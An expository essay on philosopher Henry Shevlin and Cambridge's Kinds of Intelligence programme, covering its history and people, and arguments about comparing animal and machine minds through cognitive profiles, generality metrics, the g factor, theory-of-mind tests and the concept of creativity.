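# Henry Shevlin and the Kinds of Intelligence programme at Cambridge

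## The Kinds of Intelligence programme and Shevlin's part in it

Henry Shevlin is a philosopher of cognitive science who writes about consciousness, intelligence and the minds of animals and machines. In May 2017 he joined the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and for nine years he worked there on a programme called Kinds of Intelligence. The programme brings together philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists to study how to describe and compare minds as different as those of a crow, a child and a computer program. Shevlin began as one of its postdoctoral researchers and later directed it. Much of the work is collaborative, and several of the papers that people associate with him have co-authors, in some cases a dozen.

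The programme starts from the observation that computers already beat people at many tasks, but there is no agreed account of what intelligence is, so nobody can predict with much confidence when a machine will have general intelligence. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*, the team set out to critically examine the notions of general intelligence that AI researchers use, drawing on logic, psychology and neurobiology. The ultimate aim was "mapping the space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or hybrid. The team expected this map to improve predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and assessments of its benefits and risks. *Kinds of intelligence* does not explain how the map would improve predictions, but presumably forecasters need to know which abilities AGI would require before they can estimate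 how far off it is.

### Basic terms

Shevlin and his co-authors use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to apply the same cognitive resources flexibly to a wide range of tasks. A machine with a thousand separate programs for a thousand tasks would cover a wide range without having much general intelligence, because it would not be reusing the same resources across tasks.

Narrow AI does well on specific tasks but cannot transfer that ability to others. The standard example is a program that plays Go at championship level and can do nothing else. The label fits the AI of 2017, when Shevlin arrived, much better than it fits the large language models of 2026, since a single model can now write code, translate and prove theorems. The worry about transfer remains, though. In a blog post based on a presentation by the Kinds of Intelligence team, Voudouris described AI that answers questions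 about maths and law correctly but fails on problems slightly different from familiar ones.

AGI is AI that can solve almost all the tasks that humans can solve. Some definitions are stricter. *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*, an article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Humans are the standard in both definitions, so AGI is a different idea from general intelligence. A crow might have a fair amount of general intelligence and still fail at nearly all the tasks that humans can solve.

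The g factor is something else again, and readers often confuse it with general intelligence. It comes from the study of differences between people. Those who score well on a vocabulary test also tend to score well on tests of arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and psychologists use a statistical technique, factor analysis, to summarise these positive correlations in a single factor, g. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test *i* is

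*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ

where *λ*ᵢ, the loading, expresses how strongly the test reflects the common factor, and *e*ᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that test. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other and to g, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. So g describes a pattern across a population that has taken the same tests. It does not by itself identify a mechanism inside anyone's head, and nothing guarantees that the same pattern will turn up in a population of crows or of computer programs.

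Comparative cognition is the study of mental abilities across species, using tests designed to rule out simpler explanations of success. In the Aesop's Fable task, developed for rooks, a bird has to drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. A bird that succeeds might understand that stones raise the water level, or it might only be repeating whatever last brought the food closer, so experimenters add conditions in which the two explanations predict different choices. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist who later directed the programme, adapted the task for children. According to her OECD speaker profile, she used it to separate how much children learn from getting the reward and how much from information about how the apparatus works.

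AI researchers usually score and compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Shevlin co-wrote BIG-bench, a benchmark that tests language models on more than 200 tasks, with several hundred others, including José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in the programme. Hernández-Orallo remarks on his website that the BIG-bench paper measures only performance, even though its title refers to capabilities. Performance is what a system scored on these tasks on this occasion, while a capability would explain the score and allow someone to predict the next one. Psychologists who test rooks take this distinction for granted, and much of what the programme has to offer AI research comes from taking it seriously.

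### Origins and funding

CFI opened in October 2016. Its first academic director, Huw Price, wrote in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* that it had a ten-year grant of £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and that its partners were at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The grant supports the whole centre, which ran ten projects when Price wrote. Since November 2023, CFI and two other Cambridge centres have belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

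An early project page from Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science shows that Kinds of Intelligence had a second early funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's *Creative Intelligence* records one of its grants, $214,733 for work between July 2018 and December 2019 on what creativity is and whether animals or machines can have it. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later became a third funder. It paid for RECOG-AI, a two-year project from 2021 to 2023 that developed ways to measure the cognitive capabilities of AI systems.

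The programme also had two industry partners, Google DeepMind and the robotics company Vicarious. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence described both as leading teams whose research strategy already reflected the exchange of ideas between biology and machine learning. DeepMind therefore had close ties to the programme well before it hired Shevlin, and it employed one of the programme's senior members.

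The team ran several smaller projects within the programme. These included Creative Intelligence and Consciousness and Intelligence, the second of which Shevlin led, according to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge. In another project, the team looked for knowledge that biology and AI could usefully exchange, on the premise that AI could not yet match even simple organisms at some things, such as understanding that a hidden object still exists or learning from a single example. The team also set out to collect research on very different intelligences, from bacteria to bee colonies to people, in an atlas.

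### The people

Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, was the programme's first director. She works on animal cognition and on how scientists explain and experiment, and she also directed the Templeton grant on creativity. In her manuscript *Kinds of Intelligence*, she disputes what she calls the standard view of intelligence, which counts innate behaviour and associative learning (learning by linking events that occur together) as unintelligent.

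By 2021 Cheke had recently taken over as director, and she still held the post in 2022. She is an experimental psychologist who began in animal cognition and has spent much of her career making tests comparable between animals, children and adults. For example, one memory task built for birds that hide food tests whether they recall what they hid, where and when. Cheke adapted it to study memory problems linked to ageing and obesity in people. According to a later profile for the OECD, her approach emphasises the pattern of performance over the total.

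Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia and now also Director of Research at CFI, came to the programme from work on measuring intelligence. His 2017 book, *The Measure of All Minds*, is about evaluating natural and artificial intelligence within one framework, and he has since developed methods for predicting how AI systems will do on new tasks. In an interview for the University of Cambridge, he complained that people put humans "at the pinnacle of a monolith" and treat human intelligence as the goal of AI, when it is one kind among many. In 2017 he also helped to organise a Kinds of Intelligence symposium at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. A TWIML AI podcast episode, *Kinds of intelligence*, lists the symposium's themes as the types of intelligence, the tests for them and the needs of society.

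Matthew Crosby, a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial College London, built test environments for AI, including Animal-AI, which he developed with Cheke, Halina and others. Animal-AI sets artificial agents tasks from animal cognition research, and the team first opened it to competitors in 2019. Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial and senior research scientist at DeepMind, linked the programme to industry. Karina Vold, a philosopher, was a research fellow at the centre from 2017 to 2020 and wrote with Shevlin, Crosby and Halina. The early team also included Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist known for her work on how children learn, and Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol.

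Shevlin gives his term as programme director as April 2023 to June 2026, but by September 2025 the centre listed him and John Burden, a computer scientist, as co-directors. Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *John Burden* still gave Burden that title in February 2026. Now that Shevlin's term is over, Burden is the remaining co-director, and it is unclear whether the centre has appointed another. Burden's interests suggest where the programme has been heading. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) argues that the prevailing ways of testing AI are inadequate and that evaluators should learn from the cognitive sciences, which have long assessed general intelligence in many species. Within the programme, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo lead a laboratory, CAPAIBLE, which according to Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Cognitive AI* maps the cognitive profiles of AI systems. A cognitive profile is a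 set of separate measurements of a system's abilities, rather than one overall score.

### Shevlin's posts and papers

Shevlin came to Cambridge from New York, where he had finished a doctorate at the CUNY Graduate Center in 2016 under Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher known for his writing on animal minds. His thesis was titled *Consciousness, Perception, and Short-Term Memory*, but *About me*, a page on his website, describes the doctorate as one on consciousness and animal minds. The page also says that non-human minds, animal and machine, have been his main preoccupation for the past twelve years, which dates the interest to about 2014, before he finished the doctorate. According to his CV (Shevlin, 2026), he became a researcher at CFI in May 2017, a senior researcher in January 2021, and director of Kinds of Intelligence in April 2023. He also took on a good deal of teaching, co-founded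 the centre's master's programmes in AI ethics, and has been its associate director for education since May 2023.

Shevlin also did much of the programme's convening. He founded the Kinds of Intelligence reading group, which discussed puzzles about non-human minds from philosophy of psychology and cognitive science. In early 2020, the philosopher Ali Boyle was the group's main convener and Shevlin assisted, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of Intelligence Reading Group (Lent 2020)* (2020). That term's reading included *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, in a section on AI.

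The conferences were larger. On an older, fuller CV, Shevlin lists himself as lead organiser of "Varieties of Mind" in June 2018 and joint lead organiser of "Kinds of Intelligence" in June 2019, each lasting four days. The 2019 conference was subtitled "Machine Minds", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a public lecture the day before it began. A series of workshops followed in 2021 and 2022.

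In May 2026 Shevlin joined Google DeepMind with the job title Philosopher. Varsity reported that he would work on machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, and readiness for AGI, and would continue teaching and research at Cambridge part-time. His directorship of Kinds of Intelligence ended the following month, but he remains associate director at CFI. He therefore published all his work from the programme on how to compare minds before he joined an AI company, though not before the programme partnered with one.

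The first of Shevlin's main papers on intelligence from these years was *Mapping Intelligence* (2018), which has sixteen authors, with Sankalp Bhatnagar listed first and Hernández-Orallo last. In 2019 he published *Apply Rich Psychological Terms in AI with Care* with Halina, and *The Limits of Machine Intelligence* with Vold, Crosby and Halina. He and Crosby published a short reply on the definition of AI in 2020. In 2021 he published two papers as sole author, *General Intelligence: an Ecumenical Heuristic for Artificial Consciousness Research?* and *Rethinking Creative Intelligence*.

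## The case against ranking minds on a single scale

People often talk about minds as if they could all be ranked on one line from less to more intelligent, with insects near the bottom, then rats, apes and humans, and perhaps a superintelligent machine above them. This single-scale view is much older than AI. *Mapping Intelligence*, by Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, includes a ladder of nature from a 1579 book among its maps of mind. Forecasts in which AI moves from narrow abilities through human level to superintelligence assume much the same picture. Shevlin and his colleagues made different parts of the case against it in several papers.

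### The argument and its missing step

Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), supply about half of the argument. The rest is reconstruction.

1. **Intelligence may not be one capability.** Shevlin and colleagues state this, cautiously. People already recognise mathematical, social and spatial ability as different kinds of intelligence, so the everyday notion may not pick out a single thing.
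2. **Species and machines differ in which abilities they have.** The paper states this too. Most people share the same basic set, such as working memory and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others). Other animals vary much more. By the paper's account, a wide range of organisms learn by association, a smaller set that includes bees and dogs also learn by watching their own kind, and perhaps only humans and birds work out how to do a task by reasoning about causes. Machines do not even share the evolutionary history that animals have in common.
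3. **Any single ranking therefore depends on how one weights the abilities.** This is reconstruction. The argument needs something like it, because differences in ability do not by themselves stop anyone from adding up the scores.
4. **So a cognitive profile tells us more than a rank.** The paper suggests "intelligence profiles" with many dimensions, but it does not derive them from any claim about weights.

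In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that a single score for intelligence depends on how tasks are weighted. One could sort all cognitive tasks into types, give each type a weight, score a system on every type and combine the scores into one number. One such model might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, but another that is about as plausible will give a very different figure. A cleverer formula does not help much. It could penalise a system for being very bad at something important, but somebody would still have to decide what is important and how large the penalty should be.

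### An invented example

Suppose someone scores three invented systems from 0 to 10 on navigation, language and planning, and then averages the scores in two ways.

| System | Navigation | Language | Planning | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 6 | 8.0 | 8.7 |

B beats A with equal weights, but A moves ahead once navigation counts for more than four-ninths of the total, if language and planning share the rest equally. The scores don't determine which weights are right. The order also depends on the units, since multiplying every navigation score by ten puts A ahead even with equal weights.

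C is at least as good as A and B on every ability, so it ranks first, or ties for first, under any non-negative weights. Stretching one of the scales does not change this. The argument therefore proves only that some pairs of minds have no order until somebody picks the weights. It does not rule out a machine that is better than humans at everything.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will surpass people at virtually everything. They expect humans to keep some advantages for as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. But that is a prediction about how the technology will develop, and it needs its own evidence, because someone could accept everything they say about weights and still expect a system like C.

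### The atlas of intelligence

The most detailed proposal for using profiles instead of ranks was an atlas of intelligence, which Bhatnagar and colleagues, including Shevlin, set out in 2018. The atlas would be an open repository with an inventory of cognitive systems, a catalogue of behavioural tests and a store of results. It would cover people, other animals, plants, AI systems, swarms, human-machine hybrids, extinct species and even fictional aliens. Bhatnagar and colleagues saw no consensus on which attributes matter most, so they wanted users to choose and combine the dimensions themselves.

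They objected to the habit of saying that AI is "at the level of the rat". They cite a 2017 headline in which Facebook's head of AI said that machines were not even close to a rat in general intelligence. Such a comparison does not specify which of the rat's abilities the machine has or lacks. They wanted to compare the cognitive profile of a rat with that of a particular AI system.

Most of the maps they found were figurative, based on general knowledge and intuition. Shanahan, for example, had plotted a wide range of minds by how human-like and how conscious they seemed. Such maps can include anything, but they contain no measurements. Maps based on measurements are more limited in what they can include. The example they give is a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave young children, chimpanzees and orangutans the same battery of tests, with some tasks about the physical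 world and others about social skills. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and considerably better on the social ones.

Here, almost any weighting of the tasks puts the children level with the chimpanzees or ahead of them. The weights mostly affect the size of the gap, which is close to zero if only physical tasks count and large if only social ones do. A rank alone would leave out the most interesting finding, that the children's advantage was mainly social.

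The authors also criticised a common kind of AI chart, which shows a program's score on video games as a percentage of the human score. They thought this was fine for comparing AI systems, because the human score puts different games on a common footing. But they called it "a Ptolemaic model" when used as a map of intelligence, after the astronomy that placed the Earth at the centre, because humans always sit at 100%. The score also doesn't show how the player achieved it, and the game-playing programs of the time needed orders of magnitude more training data than a person.

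The paper ends with requirements for the atlas and a preliminary survey of possible users, and nobody seems to have built the atlas in the form it describes. The closest project may be ADELE, a collaborative platform that accompanies Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Its site carries the Kinds of Intelligence name, and Cheke, Hernández-Orallo and Fernando Martínez-Plumed worked on both projects, but ADELE is for evaluating AI. A profile might contain the 14 abilities Hernández-Orallo proposed in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD. He chose abilities that a system might have separately from one another.

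### General intelligence without a single scale

Shevlin can reject a single scale for ranking minds and still talk about general intelligence, because he uses the term to mean flexibility. Shevlin and colleagues say that when we call a person more intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, we mean this flexibility, not arithmetic or processing speed. Flexibility comes in degrees, so one mind can rank above another in this respect and still be worse at navigation or memory.

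There is a difficulty here, because weights come back as soon as anyone tries to measure flexibility precisely. Shevlin and colleagues say that their concept fits well with the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, write the formal version as

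Υ(*π*) = Σ *w*_μ *V*_μ(*π*)

where *V*_μ(*π*) is how well agent *π* does in environment *μ*, *w*_μ is the weight of that environment, and the sum runs over all environments. Change the weights and the ranking may change. I think the reasonable response is that rough comparisons survive and fine ones do not. Even Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. That is enough for what Shevlin and colleagues said about AlphaGo. It would not settle whether a crow is more flexible than a current language model.

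A different worry is that flexibility leaves out some of what we call intelligence. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as adaptation when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that such adaptation is a key marker of intelligence, but thought the definition risked excluding two kinds of intelligent system.

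"Resilient experts" have so much knowledge and so many backup methods that they rarely run short. A bee navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of its own movements, so it can find its way even on an overcast day. "Fragile geniuses" do something impressive but handle uncertainty badly. Crosby and Shevlin imagine a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably get fed or dressed. They add that most of us are fragile geniuses, since without our culture and technology we would struggle to find food or build a shelter. They asked Wang to give more weight in the definition to the complexity of tasks and success at them.

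The same cases raise doubts about defining intelligence as flexibility. The bee's navigation is sophisticated but serves one purpose, and the composer's gift is limited to music. Neither shows much general intelligence in those achievements, yet both seem intelligent. So flexibility works well as a definition of *general* intelligence but less well for intelligence as a whole. Shevlin and colleagues had said that flexibility captures the key features of intelligence as a psychological concept, which looks a little too strong given the reply to Wang.

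Shevlin also applied the idea of general intelligence to machine consciousness, in *General Intelligence: An Ecumenical Heuristic for Artificial Consciousness Research?* There are many competing theories of consciousness, and many of the methods for detecting it in people and animals are hard to apply to machines. But we may soon have to decide whether some artificial system can suffer. Shevlin proposed using a rough guide that is intuitively plausible, neutral between the theories and possible to study scientifically. His candidate was general intelligence, which he described here as a capacity for robust, flexible and integrated cognition and behaviour. The more of it a machine has, on this proposal, the more seriously we should take the possibility that it is conscious. He made an earlier version of the argument in *To build conscious machines, focus on general intelligence*.

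As a guide, general intelligence only has to pick out the likelier candidates, so rough comparisons are enough. It could still mislead, though, because the composer is obviously conscious but not at all robust. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that intelligence and sentience may go together in familiar creatures but not in AI. If they are right, general intelligence would be a poor guide to sentience in AI, which is where Shevlin wants to use it.

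### How much a system can do, and how evenly

Crosby and Shevlin wanted both adaptability and success at tasks to count. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues measure two related properties separately. Capability is how much a system can do. Generality, in their sense, is how consistently it succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty before it starts to fail.

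The method starts by giving every task a difficulty *h*. Let *ψ*(*h*) be the share of tasks at difficulty *h* that the system gets right. Then

Capability: Ψ = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Spread: *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* · *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Generality: Γ = 1/*S*

Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. *M* grows when more of the successes are on hard tasks. If a system gets everything right up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, *M* is half of Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite.

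Three more invented systems attempt tasks with difficulties from 0 to 8. The first solves everything up to 4 and nothing harder. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty. The third fails everything below 4 and solves everything above it. All have a capability of 4, but their spreads are 0, 4 and about 5.7, so their generality is infinite, 0.25 and about 0.18.

In one of the paper's tests, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two of the programs, which relied on arithmetic progressions, had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed that pattern but missed simple ones that followed another. The paper also reanalysed an experiment in which 10 rats had to remember up to 72 odours. The rats' success did not drop sharply at any particular number of odours, so their generality was low. This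 casts doubt on the idea that the task measures a fixed memory capacity.

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the metric, notes that if two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one can do everything the other can, as system C could. Capability alone would therefore rank all minds on a single scale if they were perfectly general over the same tasks, with the same ordering of difficulty. The people, rats and programs in the 2021 study did not meet these conditions.

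This kind of generality differs from Shevlin's general intelligence. A machine with a thousand separate programs could score perfectly, provided that they all failed at the same difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that their measure does not replace the idea of a broad mental capacity that affects many kinds of task. The results also depend on how difficulty is measured. When the researchers assessed 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine under another. Choosing a difficulty measure therefore raises the same problem as choosing weights for abilities, though a difficulty measure is easier to state and defend than a weight for every ability.

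### The objection from the g factor

A defender of the single scale can reply that abilities tend to be correlated. The g factor summarises this pattern in people, and where the pattern holds, the choice of weights matters much less. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.56, and one researcher weights the standardised scores 0.8 and 0.2 while another reverses the weights. The two overall scores will correlate at about 0.82, compared with 0.47 if the tests were uncorrelated, so the researchers would produce broadly similar rankings despite disagreeing about some individuals.

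This is a good reason to think that overall scores can be useful within our species, but it is much less clear whether they mean anything across species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, found recent studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but said that this reading of a g factor still needs validation, particularly in primates. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, argued that animal research still relied mostly on factor analysis and similar methods, which can mislead when misapplied. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition* describes a review of 40 years of research whose authors reject the assumption that skills cluster in animals as they do in humans.

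Even strong evidence of g within several species would not justify ranking them on a single scale. Rats that do well on one test might do well on others, and the same might hold for crows, but the typical rat and the typical crow could still have quite different strengths. A single ranking would require abilities to rise together *between* kinds of mind. The same question arises for AI systems and their scores on different benchmarks.

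Nor does g measure how general any one individual is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong g could still contain a few very specialised members. Among 496 people given a set of maze puzzles, they also found some who were very general by the new measure, even though no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation.

In a footnote to *Rethinking creative intelligence*, Shevlin accepts that g is a robust psychometric instrument, but says that the concept of general intelligence and its status as a natural kind, a real division in nature, remain "deeply controversial". He uses "general intelligence" there in the psychometric sense of whatever g measures, not to mean flexibility. Later in the paper he says that research on human intelligence has benefited from working with concepts such as g instead of trying to define intelligence once and for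 all. So he doesn't object to using a single number for a specific purpose, but he has doubts about what, if anything, it corresponds to in the mind.

### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard place disputes like this one on a spectrum. Intelligence realists believe intelligence is a single, universal capacity that one can measure in any system. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to its context, with no common measure. Pluralists at the far end of the spectrum consider any comparison of intelligence between different kinds of system a mistake. On this account, when larger AI models improve across many tasks, realists will tend to see progress towards general intelligence, whereas pluralists will see better performance on particular benchmarks.

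Shevlin seems closest to one of the intermediate positions that Oldenburg and colleagues allow for, which accepts that intelligence is diverse but looks for common principles. He doubts that intelligence is one capability, but his work on animals and machines would make little sense if nobody could compare them. This position also avoids a problem that they raise for thorough pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Crosby and Shevlin called the nematode worm a "resilient idiot", but it would count as intelligent on this view because its very simple strategies let it thrive.

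Realism also does not require a single scale, though the two views are easy to confuse. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists can believe in an optimal form of intelligence without ranking all systems in one linear order, since different systems might be optimal with different resources. They count tests that do not depend on how a system works as a realist method, and cite Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds* as the most comprehensive attempt at such tests, although he does not support the single-scale view.

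## Comparing animals and machines: psychological terms and tests

Comparing a crow with a computer program requires psychological terms that apply to both and tests that are fair to both. Shevlin wrote mainly about the terms, and his colleagues built most of the tests.

### Rich psychological terms

By 2019, AI researchers were increasingly using the language of psychology to describe their systems. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, did not object to much of this. "Memory" has a technical meaning in computing with its own history, so few people will confuse it with the psychological one, and "learning" is broad enough to cover machines. They worried about what they called rich psychological terms, such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", whose use is disputed even for animals. They gave three reasons to be careful with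 these terms.

Scientists in different fields may misunderstand each other when they use the same psychological terms. Psychologists have spent forty years arguing about whether chimpanzees have theory of mind, and have raised their standards of evidence in the process. If an AI lab uses the same phrase by a looser standard, the two findings will look comparable when they aren't.

Many psychological terms carry value judgements as well as descriptions. Researchers had written of "intrinsically motivated" artificial agents and of programs with "imagination". They used these words in a technical sense, but a reader could easily conclude that the programs had desires, or even a form of moral responsibility. Shevlin and Halina feared that this could lead to moral panics, ill-considered laws, and funding cuts once the technology disappointed people.

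Their last and most speculative reason is that a familiar word can make an unfamiliar process easy to miss. The image-recognition systems of 2019 were fast and accurate at classifying ordinary images, but they needed far more examples than a person does, and tiny changes to a picture could make them misclassify it. Shevlin and Halina thought a new concept might describe this better than "perception" does, and might also fit some animals, such as octopuses or social insects. Psychologists have added to everyday vocabulary before, with "implicit bias" for example. The argument doesn't depend on the details of the 2019 systems, only on machines and animals reaching similar results in different ways. Its weakness is that Shevlin and Halina didn't propose any new terms, so it is hard to judge how much one would help.

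### What ToMnet showed

Their main example was theory of mind. A false-belief task tests whether a subject can predict what someone with a false belief will do. Suppose a man watches food go into one box and leaves the room, and someone then moves the food to a second box. A subject who expects him to go to the first box seems to understand that he has a false belief. But the subject could make the same prediction by following a simple rule about behaviour, that people go where the food was last put while they were present.

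Psychologists responded with tests designed to distinguish between the two explanations. In one kind, an animal learns firsthand how an object affects its view, then has to use that experience to work out what someone else can see. Shevlin and Halina saw an emerging consensus that chimpanzees attribute some mental states to others, though not everyone agreed.

In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues described ToMnet, a neural network trained only on the behaviour of artificial agents in a simple grid world. It learned to predict the behaviour of agents it had never seen and passed a false-belief task. Shevlin and Halina said that psychologists would call this behaviour reading rather than attributing mental states, and that this made the result more important. Psychologists had suspected that behaviour reading alone was enough to pass the classic tests, but they could not demonstrate this in animals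 because they never know an animal's full learning history.

This result is strong evidence against the test, but weaker evidence about ToMnet itself. A network trained only on behaviour may still represent more than behaviour. Children also learn a good deal about other minds by watching what people do. ToMnet might have developed internal states that track what each agent has seen, and it is not obvious when such a state would count as representing a belief.

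Shevlin and Halina accepted that AI researchers have an advantage over people who study animals because they can look inside the network, but gave two reasons not to overstate it. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the people who build them. More fundamentally, psychologists disagree about which cognitive structures underlie theory of mind in adult humans, and still rely on detailed behavioural measures to test for it. Even with a complete account of how ToMnet reaches its answers, we could not say whether to call the process theory of mind, because there is no agreed account of the human process to compare it with.

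### Creativity, the hardest case

In *Rethinking creative intelligence*, Shevlin suggested that comparative psychologists might do better to stop asking whether animals can be creative. He saw three obstacles to answering the question.

Most researchers agree that a creative act must be new and valuable. A lucky accident can be both, so they usually add a further condition, but they disagree about what it is. Some require surprise, others purpose and judgement, and others spontaneity, meaning a degree of independence from deliberate control. An animal could easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. Scientists with competing theories usually agree roughly on what the theories are about, but Shevlin thought that creativity researchers did not.

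Whether an animal has done something new depends on how finely we divide up behaviour. A New Caledonian crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight piece of wire into a hook to retrieve food, but researchers later linked this to the way wild crows of the same species bend twigs. If we count any difference in the action or the setting, almost everything an animal does is new. Requiring a wholly new category of action would rule out even a painter's first attempt at a new form, because it is still painting.

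Value is no easier to assess. Most animals probably can't evaluate their own ideas, so we would have to judge an idea's value by something like its contribution to survival. The kea, a New Zealand parrot, is strongly attracted to new objects. This was fairly safe when the birds had few predators, and may be a liability now that people have introduced cats and weasels. But these predators don't affect whether a kea's problem-solving is creative.

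Psychologists have several tests of human creativity, but these may measure only related abilities, such as thinking of many different answers. A 2010 review of 45 brain-imaging studies found little overlap between the brain areas involved in different creativity tasks. There are also useful tests for animals. Karen Pryor rewarded porpoises only when they did something she had not seen them do before, and they soon produced many new behaviours. This is good evidence of improvisation, but whether it is also evidence of creativity depends on which of the rival definitions we use.

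Shevlin proposed that comparative psychologists drop the concept of creativity altogether, a position he called Strong Rejectionism. A weaker version would suspend the concept until the science improves. On the strong version, "creative" is like "witty" and "charismatic", useful in everyday conversation but unsuited to comparing species. Researchers would instead study things like innovation, exploration, neophilia (attraction to novelty) and behavioural plasticity, and stipulate a definition for each. They have already done this with memory. Because nobody could establish whether birds relive past events, researchers began to speak of "episodic-like memory" and tested whether birds represent what happened, where and when.

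Shevlin considers the objection that "innovation" raises the same problem, since it depends on novelty just as much as "creativity" does. He replies that a stipulated definition leaves no further question about whether the animal is *really* innovative. That seems right, but comparison is still difficult, because two laboratories with different thresholds for novelty would each get a clear answer about Betty, and the answers might conflict.

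He did not regard his arguments as decisive, and he expected most of the abilities we associate with creativity to be common in other species. In a footnote, he suggested that strong rejectionism might also suit AI research, because engineers can try to build machines that produce new and valuable outputs without deciding whether the machines are creative. This goes further than his and Halina's advice to use rich terms carefully and keep learning from the disputes about them. The difference makes some sense, because psychologists broadly agree on what theory of mind would be but argue about how to detect it.

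### Whether associative learning counts as intelligent

Halina's manuscript *Kinds of Intelligence* denies that association and intelligence exclude each other. Sceptics about clever animals often assume that they do, objecting that the animal has merely learned by association.

She first criticises a story about the digger wasp. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it checks inside. In the 1870s, the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during each check, and the wasp repeated the check some forty times. Philosophers have retold this ever since as proof of mindless routine. But Fabre also reported that some wasps did not keep repeating the check, and in later experiments wasps adapted, some after a few trials and others after many.

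Halina then argues that "association" does not name one simple mechanism. Some researchers describe a form they call unlimited associative learning, in which an animal can link new combinations of sights, sounds and actions, connect events separated in time, and build new associations on old ones. They attribute it to almost all vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, including octopuses. In people, one study found that differences in associative learning predicted the g factor after controlling for working memory and processing speed.

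Causal reasoning is not always the cleverer method either. In the trap-tube task, a subject must get food out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap. Birds and apes that succeed may only have learned a rule about which way to push. But when psychologists gave the task to human adults, who presumably know that unsupported objects fall, their performance also looked more like following a rule than reasoning about causes.

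If Halina is right, finding out whether association produced a behaviour doesn't settle whether the behaviour is intelligent. The controls that psychologists use are still worthwhile because they distinguish between explanations of a particular success, but it is a mistake to treat association as unintelligent by definition. This matters for AI because many of the systems in the tests below learned from rewards. Shevlin similarly doubts that a behaviour stops being creative because reinforcement learning produced it.

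Halina recommends looking for the signatures of an ability instead of simple success. But the evidence in comparative cognition often does not decide between hypotheses, as Halina (2024) finds in *Animal Minds* when considering whether animals reason about things they cannot observe, such as forces and mental states.

### Why failure is also ambiguous

An animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. It may not see the relevant difference between two objects, or it may lack the limbs to use the tool. It may also know what to do but be unable to control an impulse. For example, a hungry animal that sees food behind a transparent barrier might understand that it has to go round and still lunge at the food.

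People also do badly on some of these tests. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) reports that children do not reliably bend wire spontaneously, as the crow Betty famously did, until they are 8 to 10 years old. Some adults avoid a trap even when it is on top of the tube, where nothing could fall into it, but this hardly shows that they misunderstand gravity.

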